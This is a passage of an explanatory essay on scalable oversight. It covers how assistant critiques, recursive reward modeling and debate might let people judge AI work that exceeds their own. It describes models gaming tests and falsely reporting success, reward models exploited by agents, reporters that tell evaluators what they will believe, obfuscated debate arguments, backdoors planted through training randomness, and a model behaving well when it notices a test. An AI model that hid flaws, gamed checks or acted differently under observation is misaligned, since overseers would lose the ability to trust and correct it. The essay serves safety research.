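# Can AI-assisted evaluation keep pace with AI systems that outperform people?

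## Judging work that is better than your own

People train and check AI systems largely by judging what those systems produce. In AI-assisted evaluation, the judges get help from another AI model, usually one that points out flaws. This is part of *scalable oversight*, the research problem of supervising systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate directly. It matters most when a system's work is better than anything its judges could have done.

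Suppose a model submits a 5,000-line change to a database system, with a note that the new version is faster and safe. The engineer reviewing it is competent, but she could not have written it. She can run a benchmark to confirm that queries finish sooner. She will find it much harder to establish whether the database still holds every customer's data after a power cut during a write. Reading all 5,000 lines would take her days, and she could still miss a subtle fault. She has to accept or reject the change anyway, and if the model's developers use her verdict as training data, it will also shape the next version of the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger case of the same kind, in which people could not reliably tell whether a million lines of very complicated code follow the user's intentions or are dangerous to run.

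### How verdicts become training

The standard way to train a model on such verdicts is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare the model's outputs, often two at a time, and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, on these verdicts to predict how a person would score outputs nobody has seen. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. Developers use a reward model because people don't have time to judge every output. In one early case, training ran for about 300,000 episodes but used only about 50,000 human comparisons, according to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, who has worked on the problem at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

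The model whose outputs people judge is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps everything that has happened so far to probabilities for the next action. Training rewards the policy for outputs that people judge to be good, so correctness matters only to the extent that it affects their judgment. Imagine two versions of the database change, one that keeps a slow safety step and one that drops it and runs faster. An engineer who misses the omission will prefer the faster version, and training will then make such omissions more likely, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn that a model may learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases.

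Blind spots that evaluators share do more harm than random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

The effect is easiest to see when there is a true score for comparison. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. During training, the reward model's estimate of the agent's play kept rising while the actual game score plummeted. Freezing the reward model made this worse than necessary, because new human feedback during training can close the loopholes an agent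 exploits, but only if people recognise them.

Models in use in 2026 also produce work that looks more finished than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar overselling in everyday use, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Neither source isolates the cause. In coding, the reward can come from automatic tests as well as from people, so flawed human judgement may explain only part of this behaviour.

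### Evaluators, assistants and the gap between them

An *evaluator* is the person, or the person with AI help, who judges the policy's output. The engineer alone is one evaluator, and the engineer with an AI reviewer is another. A policy is *superhuman* on a task if its work is better than the best available human judges could produce or check unaided. This standard is demanding because a database change can be beyond this engineer but still within reach of the few people who designed the storage engine.

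An *assistant* is an AI model that helps the evaluator. Developers often train it from the same base model as the policy, and Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to do both jobs. They reasoned that any information the model has about its mistakes when it writes an answer should also be available when it criticises one. As an assistant, the model writes a *critique*, a statement of a specific flaw in an output. In one of their examples, the model had to summarise the setting of a story and placed it in a medieval kingdom. Its critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, which a reader with the story at hand can check in seconds.

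The *capability gap* is how much better the policy is at the task than the unaided evaluator. It has no common unit, so each experiment has to measure it in its own way. Burns and colleagues used models in place of human supervisors, and their models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Other researchers compare accuracy on a shared set of questions. In some well-known experiments there was no gap. Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw their model's critiques, but OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a plain-language account of the same work, acknowledges that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary and that the models were no more capable than people. So the result shows that critiques save labour and catch oversights, but not whether they help an evaluator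 who is less capable than the model.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed giving human evaluators help in stages, a method they called *recursive reward modeling*. People first train an agent on a task that they can judge alone. That agent then helps them judge a more capable agent on a harder task, and so on. To train an agent that writes research papers, for example, they would first train a reviewing agent to check whether a paper's experiments are sound and whether its text reflects the results. The proposal assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, and that each assistant's job is simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge. The evaluator must also divide up the judgement without leaving anything out, because the new agent may change any neglected aspect of the work arbitrarily. The 2018 paper left open whether an early assistant's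 small mistakes grow into larger ones at later stages.

### Noticing, stating and confirming a flaw

Suppose the database change gets its speed from a shortcut. The old code wrote each transaction to disk before confirming it to the client. The new code confirms first and writes a moment later. If the power fails in between, a payment is lost after the customer has received confirmation.

An assistant can change the engineer's verdict on this only if three things happen. First, the assistant has to *notice* the shortcut among 5,000 lines. Second, it has to *state* the problem in a critique that names the function, the order of the two operations and the circumstances in which data are lost. Third, the engineer has to *confirm* the problem, either by opening the function and seeing that the reply goes out before the write, or by cutting the power to a test machine and counting the payments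 that remain. Saunders and colleagues rely on the third step being easy because, as they put it, verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs.

Each step can fail separately. The assistant may not detect the fault, or it may detect that something is wrong without putting it into words. Saunders and colleagues measured this second possibility by comparing how well their models could tell flawed answers from good ones with how well they could explain the flaws. The engineer may also be unable to confirm a fault, such as one that appears only if four processes interleave in one particular order out of many thousands. She might read an accurate critique of that fault, fail to follow it, and be unable to tell it from an equally plausible false alarm. If she accepts every critique to be safe, she will reject good changes.

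Written as probabilities, the chance that a given flaw affects the judgement is

$$P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{state} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{confirm} \mid \text{state}).$$

In a hypothetical case where the assistant notices 90% of flaws, states 80% of those it notices, and the engineer confirms 70% of those stated, about half of all flaws (50.4%) are reflected in the verdict. A better assistant that notices every flaw raises this only to 56%. If it also stated every flaw, the figure would be 70%, limited by how often the engineer confirms them. Much of the disagreement is about how far that confirmation rate falls as the work gets harder, and whether a better assistant can keep it up by explaining flaws better.

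### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and ground truth

The answer depends partly on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task* has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ, as they do over what a research paper implies. The database change raises a crisp question, whether it loses confirmed payments, and a fuzzy one, whether the new design will be a burden to maintain in five years.

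Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy doesn't determine how easy it is to check. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy on this definition, since nobody can spell out the criteria, but people do it almost without error. The fault with the four processes is crisp, because experts would agree about it once they saw it, but finding it could take weeks. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that are fuzzy and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. On those tasks, people can't expose the error by applying a clear criterion or getting a second opinion.

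Showing that a judgement is wrong requires the *ground truth*, which is the correct verdict on an output, established independently of the evaluation under test. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) frames the whole problem as sorting outputs into good and bad without access to the ground truth. In experiments, researchers choose tasks where they can obtain it some other way. They run the code, pay experts who know more than the evaluators in the study, or plant a flaw in an output so that they know the altered version is probably worse. But Leike points out that past a certain level there are no better experts to hire, and that planted flaws may not resemble the ones models produce by themselves.

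Where ground truth does exist, a common yardstick is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. Their question was how much of a strong model's ability survives when its training labels come from a weak model, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes their measure out as a fraction. With an assisted evaluator's score in place of the strong student's, it becomes

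$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{assisted score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}.$$

The weak score is the evaluator's score without help. The strong ceiling is the strong model's score when it can use its full ability, which Burns and colleagues estimated by training it on ground truth. If engineers alone judge 60% of database changes correctly, engineers with an assistant 75%, and the strong model at its best 90%, then PGR is the 15-point gain divided by the 30-point gap, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the assistance made no difference, and 1 means it closed the gap. PGR falls below 0 when the help misleads people, and rises above 1 when the evaluators know things that the strong model doesn't.

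PGR has two limitations. All three scores need ground truth, so nobody can compute PGR on tasks where no one can establish the right answer. And if the scores are average accuracies, PGR treats all errors alike, so approving a change that destroys data lowers an evaluator's score no more than approving one with a clumsy interface.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of October 2026, AI systems are better at parts of mathematics and coding than most of the people who might check their work, though this is not true of all kinds of tasks. In January, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that models "aren't really superhuman yet" and that people can read and understand their outputs. That description no longer fits the strongest systems in those two fields.

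*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), from OpenAI, reports that models caught more bugs than human contractors paid for code review. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and an AI rater at Google DeepMind judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of them, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people on 80.6%. The people were online participants who had not been selected for fact-checking skill, so the comparison is with ordinary checkers, not the best available. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, the human majority did better and was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater.

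Fuzzy work has progressed more slowly. Leike reports in the January essay that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and that they don't really know why. So the engineer with the database change is now in an ordinary position for some of her questions, but for others her own judgement is still about as good as any available.

Researchers hold three views on whether assisted evaluation can keep pace with the model being evaluated. One is that it can, because evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, as Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast, and because an assistant built from the same model improves along with it. Another is that it can keep pace only up to a point, because critiques improve a judgement only through flaws that the evaluator can confirm, even if the assistant notices many more. The third is that evaluation need not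 keep pace on every aspect of quality, as long as it catches outputs that are dangerous, deceptive or badly wrong.

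## The case that it can: an assistant built from the same model

AI systems keep taking on harder tasks, but the hardest task that a person can reliably evaluate stays about where it is. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, drew this as a graph and expected RLHF to start failing at the point where the systems pass the people. He wanted evaluators to have help that improves along with the systems, an idea he had been writing about since March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Saunders and colleagues, a team that included Leike, tried a simple version in which the helper is the same model whose work needs checking. Put together, their argument has four premises:

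1. The assistant shares the policy's weights, the numbers in which a trained model's knowledge is stored, so it knows what the policy knows.
2. Recognising a flaw is easier than avoiding it.
3. People can train a model to write good critiques, because judging a critique is easier than judging the work it criticises.
4. The evaluator can confirm a flaw once the assistant has pointed it out.

On this argument, the assistant helps more as the policy improves. Suppose a made-up scale scores each possible flaw from 0 to 100 by how hard it is to spot. Today's model avoids flaws up to 40 when it writes code and recognises flaws up to 60 when it reviews code. The engineer with the database change recognises flaws up to 50 on her own, so she finds the policy's flaws between 40 and 50 without help, and the assistant adds those between 50 and 60. Next year's model avoids flaws up to 70 and recognises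 them up to 85. The engineer now finds none of the remaining flaws on her own, but the assistant can help her find those between 70 and 85, as long as it states them clearly and she can confirm them. The assistant's contribution has risen from 10 points to 15, although the engineer is no better than before.

Flaws above 85 still get through. The premises also don't establish how the gap between avoiding flaws and recognising them changes as models improve, so it could shrink. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, but had no strong reason to believe this was a fundamental trend.

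In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike writes that recursive reward modeling only has to scale far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI set up a team around this plan in 2023. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

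### What shared weights guarantee

Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to critique them. A separate critic weaker than the summariser might have missed flaws that the summariser had the knowledge to recognise, and a stronger critic won't exist when the summariser is the best model available. The training took place in rounds. The researchers first trained a model on summaries written by people. Labellers then marked whether that model's summaries had flaws, critiqued the summaries and rewrote them. Later, labellers judged critiques that a model had written. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on all the data collected so far.

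Using the same model for both jobs ensures that the assistant won't miss a flaw because it is less capable than the policy. It doesn't help with anything the model never learned. If the model learned from an outdated manual that a certain disk command returns only after the data are safely stored, it may rely on that when it writes the database change and miss the mistake when it reviews the change. The model may also fail to use what it does know when asked for a critique.

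In a 2023 talk, Leike proposed using planted flaws to test whether an AI assistant helps people evaluate answers. One copy of a model plants a flaw in an answer, and researchers train another copy to help people find it. Evaluators see either the original or the altered answer, some with the assistant and some without. If the assistant fails to report the flaw, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the same model came up with it. An audience member objected that the assistant might detect signs of tampering without understanding the flaw. Leike agreed that such clues could be hard to remove.

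Training on critiques can also, in principle, take a model beyond what its trainers know. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security hole that nobody has discovered. If people label code as safe or unsafe, they will label code with this hole as safe, and a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same. If they judge critiques instead, they can read a description of the hole and confirm that it's real. A model that learns which critiques people will confirm may report a hole that no person had thought to look for. Their own experiment couldn't show this, because they trained the model to imitate critiques written by people, and they note that such a model is unlikely to produce a critique that no labeller would have written.

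### When the policy has more training, time or tools

The claim that the assistant has the same knowledge as the policy is strongest in the setting Saunders and colleagues studied, where the two had the same training and both read a short text and wrote a short reply. But policies often have advantages that an assistant lacks.

Saunders and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, and they say they don't know whether their results would hold if it trained both the answers and the critiques. Suppose a developer copies a model to make an assistant and then gives the original another million practice problems in database programming. The two no longer have the same weights, and the original may have learned techniques that the assistant has never seen. The developer can restore the shared knowledge by making a new assistant from the latest version. But the extra practice was in writing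 changes that pass, and it may have done little to improve the model's ability to find faults.

Leike addressed this in a 2024 talk by adding a condition. If detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, and if developers have brought out the full ability of the monitoring model, then a policy of similar size can't misbehave undetected. The claim is weaker than it may seem, because developers would have to meet the condition again for each new policy, and they can't easily tell when they have met it.

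Two models with identical weights can still differ in what they know if one has spent longer on the problem. For example, the policy might work on the database change for ten hours and run 200 simulated power cuts, one of which loses a payment, then leave this out of its note to the engineer. The failure is recorded in the policy's working log but not in its weights, so an assistant that gets ten minutes and only the finished code has to rediscover the problem. Developers can narrow the gap by giving the assistant more time and the log, if the log is complete. But evaluation is appealing largely because it takes less effort than doing the work, and an assistant that needs as many hours as the policy loses some of that advantage.

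Tools have a similar effect. A policy that can run the code it writes will learn things about that code that an assistant may never work out if it can only read it. In all of these cases, the argument holds only if the assistant gets comparable resources, or if recognising flaws is so much easier than avoiding them that the assistant can manage with fewer.

### What a limited judge can decide

Saunders and colleagues support the use of critiques with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they need. The analogy comes from *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. It treats the human judge as a computer that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The models have unlimited computing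 power, but the judge can't simply trust them. The aim is to find out which problems the judge can still decide correctly.

A judge working alone can decide the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Training a model to imitate people extends only to the same problems, since people have to solve a problem before they can demonstrate the solution.

If a model supplies the answer and the judge only checks it, together they can solve problems in NP, where every correct "yes" has evidence that the judge can check in polynomial time. (In co-NP, every correct "no" has such evidence.) One example is 3-SAT, which Saunders and colleagues used as a test task. The model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a logical formula holds. Finding such a choice may mean searching through a vast number of combinations, but checking one only requires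 reading the clauses once. RLHF corresponds to NP because people check solutions that the model has found.

Some answers are good only if nothing at all is wrong with them, and a critic can help with those. The database change is safe if no confirmed payment disappears, whatever the moment at which the power fails. Write $x$ for the change, $y$ for the moment of failure and $V(x,y)$ for the engineer's check that the change survives a failure at that moment. She wants to know whether there is a change that passes every such check:

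$$\exists x\ \forall y\ V(x,y).$$

She can't try every $y$. But a critic with unlimited computing power, rewarded for finding a moment at which the change fails, will find one if it exists. The engineer therefore has to check only the moment the critic names, and she can accept the change if it works at that moment. Problems of this form make up the second level of what computer scientists call the *polynomial hierarchy*.

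A critique can also be wrong, for instance if it describes a failure that the hardware makes impossible. Another model can then criticise the critique. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and moves the judge up one level. A debate whose number of turns can grow with the size of the problem reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out which player can force a win at the board game Hex on a board of any size.

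| Arrangement | What the judge has to do | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Solve the problem | P |
| One model answers | Check the answer | NP and co-NP |
| One model answers, another criticises | Check one critique | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Two models debate at length | Check where the debate ends up | PSPACE |

Computer scientists believe that each row covers more problems than the one above, though nobody has proved it.

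Leike uses the same levels to describe recursive reward modeling. He argues that with one layer of assistance, people could supervise all the alignment research whose flaws they could confirm if someone pointed them out. He thinks this would already get them very far. The difficulty is knowing which level a task is on. If the only way to prove a bug is a complicated test case, the evaluator needs another assistant to check the test case for mistakes. Leike also worries that a system might be better than its overseers at telling these levels apart, and behave well only on tasks they can judge.

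The mathematics depends on assumptions that real evaluations don't meet. In the theory, the critic finds any fault that exists, but a real assistant that finds none in 5,000 lines may have missed one. The judge never makes a mistake in a check, whereas people do, and often the same ones. Each problem also has an exact check $V$, which fuzzy tasks lack. Finally, the judge is allowed polynomial time, which can be far more than a person has. A check whose length grows with the cube of the number of lines counts as feasible in theory, but would take 125 billion steps for this change.

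Saunders and colleagues ran a small test of whether the extra level helps in practice. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one that its human author had deliberately made misleading, and used their largest model to pick out the honest one. In one version, the model scored each summary directly for flaws. In the other, it wrote several critiques of each summary and scored how helpful the best one was, as in a simple two-step debate. Writing more critiques improved the second method, but it never did as well as direct scoring and seemed to level off below it, so they expected simple debate to work less well than RLHF on this task. However, debate should matter most on tasks that people can't judge without help, and these summaries aren't such a task.

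### Whether checking is easier than doing

The claim that flaws are easier to recognise than to avoid is a case of a broader principle, that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike's 2022 essay supports this principle with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build.

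His most relevant example is academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet when the conference had separate committees review the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, though. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the submissions, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right.

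The essay lists exceptions too. It's easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is genuine. Low-quality food supplements often flood the market because buyers need a laboratory to find out what is in them.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that much of the principle's appeal comes from a biased sample of problems. People who think about P and NP get used to problems in NP, which is by definition the class where checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

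One answer is that a buyer doesn't have to decide every case. If she asks for a program that halts and receives one she can't understand, she can reject it and ask for another. This works well when the supplier is trying to help, but less well against a process that searches for whatever gets past her, such as training on her approval. The author of a program can also stick to methods she understands, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives.

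Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argues that people couldn't verify a powerful AI system's contributions to alignment research, and so couldn't safely rely on them. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this view probably wrong and clearly overconfident, since in almost every area of research and development he finds verifying work much easier than producing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano to this point. People can hand research over to AI systems and keep the good results if checking is easy, but otherwise they will get polished work with faults they can't see.

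A counting argument for the pessimistic view leaves out how research proposals come about. Suppose that $2^{200}$ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, and that $2^{100}$ of those would work. A system that picks at random among the promising ones finds a working proposal with probability $2^{-100}$, less than one in a million trillion trillion. Choosing proposals that look even more promising need not improve the odds. But the same count would apply to human researchers, and their convincing proposals aren't almost all worthless. A person who is trying to find the truth doesn't pick at random among proposals that look promising.

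That reply also weakens another of Leike's arguments. He says if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so human research would be stuck as well. But colleagues who read a person's proposal also rely on her honesty. She may make mistakes, but she is unlikely to have chosen them for being easy to overlook. Reviewers have less reason to trust a policy trained on their approval in this way.

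Leike accepts that the principle has exceptions. In the 2023 talk, he said the important question is whether it fails for the tasks people care about, and he grants in his essay that recursive reward modeling won't work well where it does. The same-model argument also doesn't need an unaided person to tell good work from bad, because the person has an assistant about as capable as the policy. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) likewise says that alignment research is substantially easier to evaluate than to produce, "especially when provided with evaluation assistance". Assisted judges can also be strict, discarding work when the assistant points out a step for which the policy can't give evidence. They will lose some good work this way, which Leike thinks may be tolerable in alignment research.

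This answers the claim that verification is never easier, but it doesn't show that the advantage is large enough. In theory it can be enormous, since *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves that access to a verifier can make some otherwise intractable generation problems tractable. But the proof assumes a verifier that can always determine whether a partly written text can be finished in a way that meets the requirements, and nobody has such a verifier for research.

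Research can take far longer to vet than a conference review suggests. Psychologists built on some findings for years before attempts to repeat them failed. A few hours may be enough to recognise a bad paper, but telling a sound paper from an excellent one, or ruling out fraud, can take months. Some mistakes are tolerable if many AI systems pursue different ideas in parallel and safety doesn't depend on any one result. The advantage probably also varies across alignment research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts are easier to evaluate than others, so assisted evaluation could work for some parts and fail for the rest.

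### Judging work without trying it out

Many of the everyday examples depend on seeing the outcome. Spectators watch the goals go in, and phone reviewers use the phones for a week. In his 2022 essay, Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation is without such feedback, and asks whether judging code is still easier than writing it if you can't run it.

A reviewer might be unable to run an AI system's code safely because it could contain a trojan, a hidden part that does harm. Leike suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can answer a non-trivial question about what a program does for all programs. A better assistant can't get around the theorem, but people can insist on code written in a style that is easier to check. They still have to know what to look for. In Leike's example, a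 malicious system plants a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers in its training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would see nothing wrong with the training code.

In 2024, Leike described an experiment that comes close to his question. People judged whether programs written by a model were correct, without running them or writing tests. The researchers already knew from tests which programs worked. Judges who had help from a critic model that OpenAI had trained to find bugs were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". The critic had become better at finding bugs, but it was unclear how much this helped the people who read its critiques.

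Testing also has limits. Leike describes a hypothetical model that predicts biological processes accurately but can't explain them, and uses its predictions to design a drug. An assistant built from the same model can't explain the processes either, so people would have to test the drug in human trials, which could miss side effects that develop very slowly. Leike concedes that in this case people with an assistant are no better at evaluating drugs than the model is at designing them.

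## The case that it cannot: people act only on flaws they can check

The same-model argument holds only if the engineer can confirm a flaw once her assistant points it out. As the policy improves, more of the flaws left in its work may be ones she can't confirm even with an accurate critique. A better assistant would then find more flaws without improving her verdict.

This limit is the *checkable-flaw ceiling*: a critique improves a judgement only if the evaluator can tell a valid critique from an invalid one. Accepting valid critiques isn't enough, since an engineer who accepts everything does that too. Suppose a share $v$ of the critiques that reach her are valid, and that she accepts valid critiques at rate $a$ and invalid ones at rate $b$. The chance that a critique she accepts is valid is

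$$\frac{va}{va+(1-v)b}.$$

If a reviewer accepts valid and invalid critiques at the same rate, the critiques she accepts are no more likely to be valid than the rest, and her review has added nothing. If half the critiques are valid and she accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the others, a critique she accepts has a 90% chance of being valid. She can confirm a flaw without understanding its cause. For example, if a test machine loses a payment in a power cut, she can see that the flaw exists even if nobody can find the line of code responsible. The limit on human checking applies to flaws that the assistant can neither explain in a way she can follow nor demonstrate in a way she can trust.

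Some invented figures show how the share of flaws caught could fall while the assistant improves. At first the assistant notices 60% of flaws and states 80% of those, and the engineer confirms 90% of the critiques:

$$0.60 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \approx 43\%.$$

Later, a stronger assistant notices 95% of the flaws in a stronger policy's work. But these flaws are harder, and she can confirm only 30% of the critiques:

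$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.30 \approx 23\%.$$

She would have to confirm 57% of the flaws the assistant states to catch the same share as before. Even if the assistant noticed and stated every flaw, she would still catch only 30%. But a stronger policy may make fewer mistakes, so fewer flaws could escape even if she catches a smaller share. If the first policy left 100 flaws in its work and the second left 40, the number that escape would fall from 57 to 31. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the 31 can do.

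### Trusting the assistant instead of checking it

The engineer could act on flaws she can't check if she trusted her assistant, but its record covers only critiques she could check. If she has checked 1,000 of them and all were right, she might accept the next one unchecked, as a patient accepts a diagnosis from a doctor with a good record. Yet an assistant could earn that record without being honest.

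The best-known account of this difficulty is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using devices whose combined operation people can't follow. The system contains a predictor, a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions that lead to footage they would rate highly. They give a high rating to footage that shows a diamond on its pedestal, even if the diamond is a fake or someone has tampered with the camera.

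The predictor must take the tampering into account, or it couldn't predict the footage. This knowledge is *latent*, meaning it's present in the model but doesn't appear in the output. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

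Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and answers with that. Both give the same answer to every training question, so the training data don't favour either. When the footage would fool a person, their answers differ, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

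Christiano and colleagues considered whether AI assistants could solve this by improving people's understanding. They generously assumed that debate, recursive reward modeling or some similar method produces assistants that honestly explain whatever they can. They still found that training could produce a human simulator, which would now imitate a better-informed person. Training gives a model any knowledge that improves its predictions, and turning that knowledge into explanations might take far more computation than acquiring it did. They give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A more powerful version could well take less computation to train than a model that explains why a particular protein folds as it does. In the vault, the system might corrupt a computer's memory through a property of transistors that no assistant trained with the available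 computation could teach people to recognise.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure, and they required a solution to cost little more than training the original system. A developer willing to spend several times as much on explanations might avoid the counterexample. Christiano and colleagues also thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already computed most of what an honest answer needs.

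A later proof makes part of the problem exact. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer honest if it is the one that the model itself considers most probable. If $Y$ is the fact in question and $o$ is what the model observes, the answer $y$ is honest when, for every alternative $\hat y$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(Y=y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(Y=\hat y \mid o).$$

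One of their examples is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. If her labels contain mistakes with a pattern that the model can learn, a model that earns the highest possible reward in every situation will reproduce those mistakes, so it is certain to be dishonest. Now suppose that all her training labels are right, but that she would be wrong about some other kind of code. A training method that selects models only by their performance may still produce one that predicts her labels instead of reporting its own beliefs.

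The result for perfect labels establishes a possibility but not its likelihood. It also doesn't cover training methods that favour honest models for some other reason, such as feedback based on evidence about the models' internal workings. But the evaluator in the proof can be any mechanism, including a person with an AI assistant. Better assistance lets the person judge more questions correctly, but the problem remains for the rest.

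The same reasoning applies to the assistant. Developers who reward it when people confirm its critiques might get a model that reports every flaw it notices, or one that reports only the flaws people will confirm. The engineer's 1,000 checked critiques are consistent with both. The second kind of model would leave out the flaws she can't check, so she would get no warning of them. If this cut the share of noticed flaws that the assistant reports from 80% to 40%, the share caught in the second calculation above would fall from 23% to 11%.

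### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest assistant that knows the work is flawed may still be unable to prove it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests of debate in which people played the judge and both debaters. A debater defending a wrong answer could often make an *obfuscated argument*, one with an error that neither debater could locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. An honest debater can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, arguing first that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and then that it has none above $X$. At least one of these steps must be false. But if the honest debater could reliably tell which, and keep doing so as the ranges got smaller, she could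 factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why her own argument is easier to check.

They had no such answer for the physics questions in their tests, which included problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. In their method for building an obfuscated argument, the debater starts with the answer she has to defend. She picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, but has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. She argues for that claim and for the step from it to the answer, then repeats the procedure. After many rounds, she either is defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

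The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each when the debaters had written out less than half of each argument. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 steps should be only 74% sure that all of them are correct, if the errors are independent. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so are almost all the steps of an obfuscated one, so a judge who can check only a few steps will usually see no difference.

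This weakens the complexity-theory argument for assisted evaluation, which assumes that debaters can always find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources. In the analogy, this corresponds to the class MA, which is like NP except that the checker can use random numbers and may occasionally make a mistake.

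The tests show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often AI systems would. Barnes has since acknowledged that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics. She suggested in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, that they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that a single error wouldn't invalidate the whole argument.

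### Why machine errors may be harder to spot

The ceiling matters more if AI systems make errors that people struggle to confirm. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect machine errors in research to be harder to spot than human ones, and an assistant would help with some of these difficulties more than others.

Assistants should help reviewers most with unfamiliar mistakes. Reviewers look for errors that people tend to make, but an AI system may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could read the name and behave well during the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not check for it, but she would see the problem at once if an assistant pointed it out.

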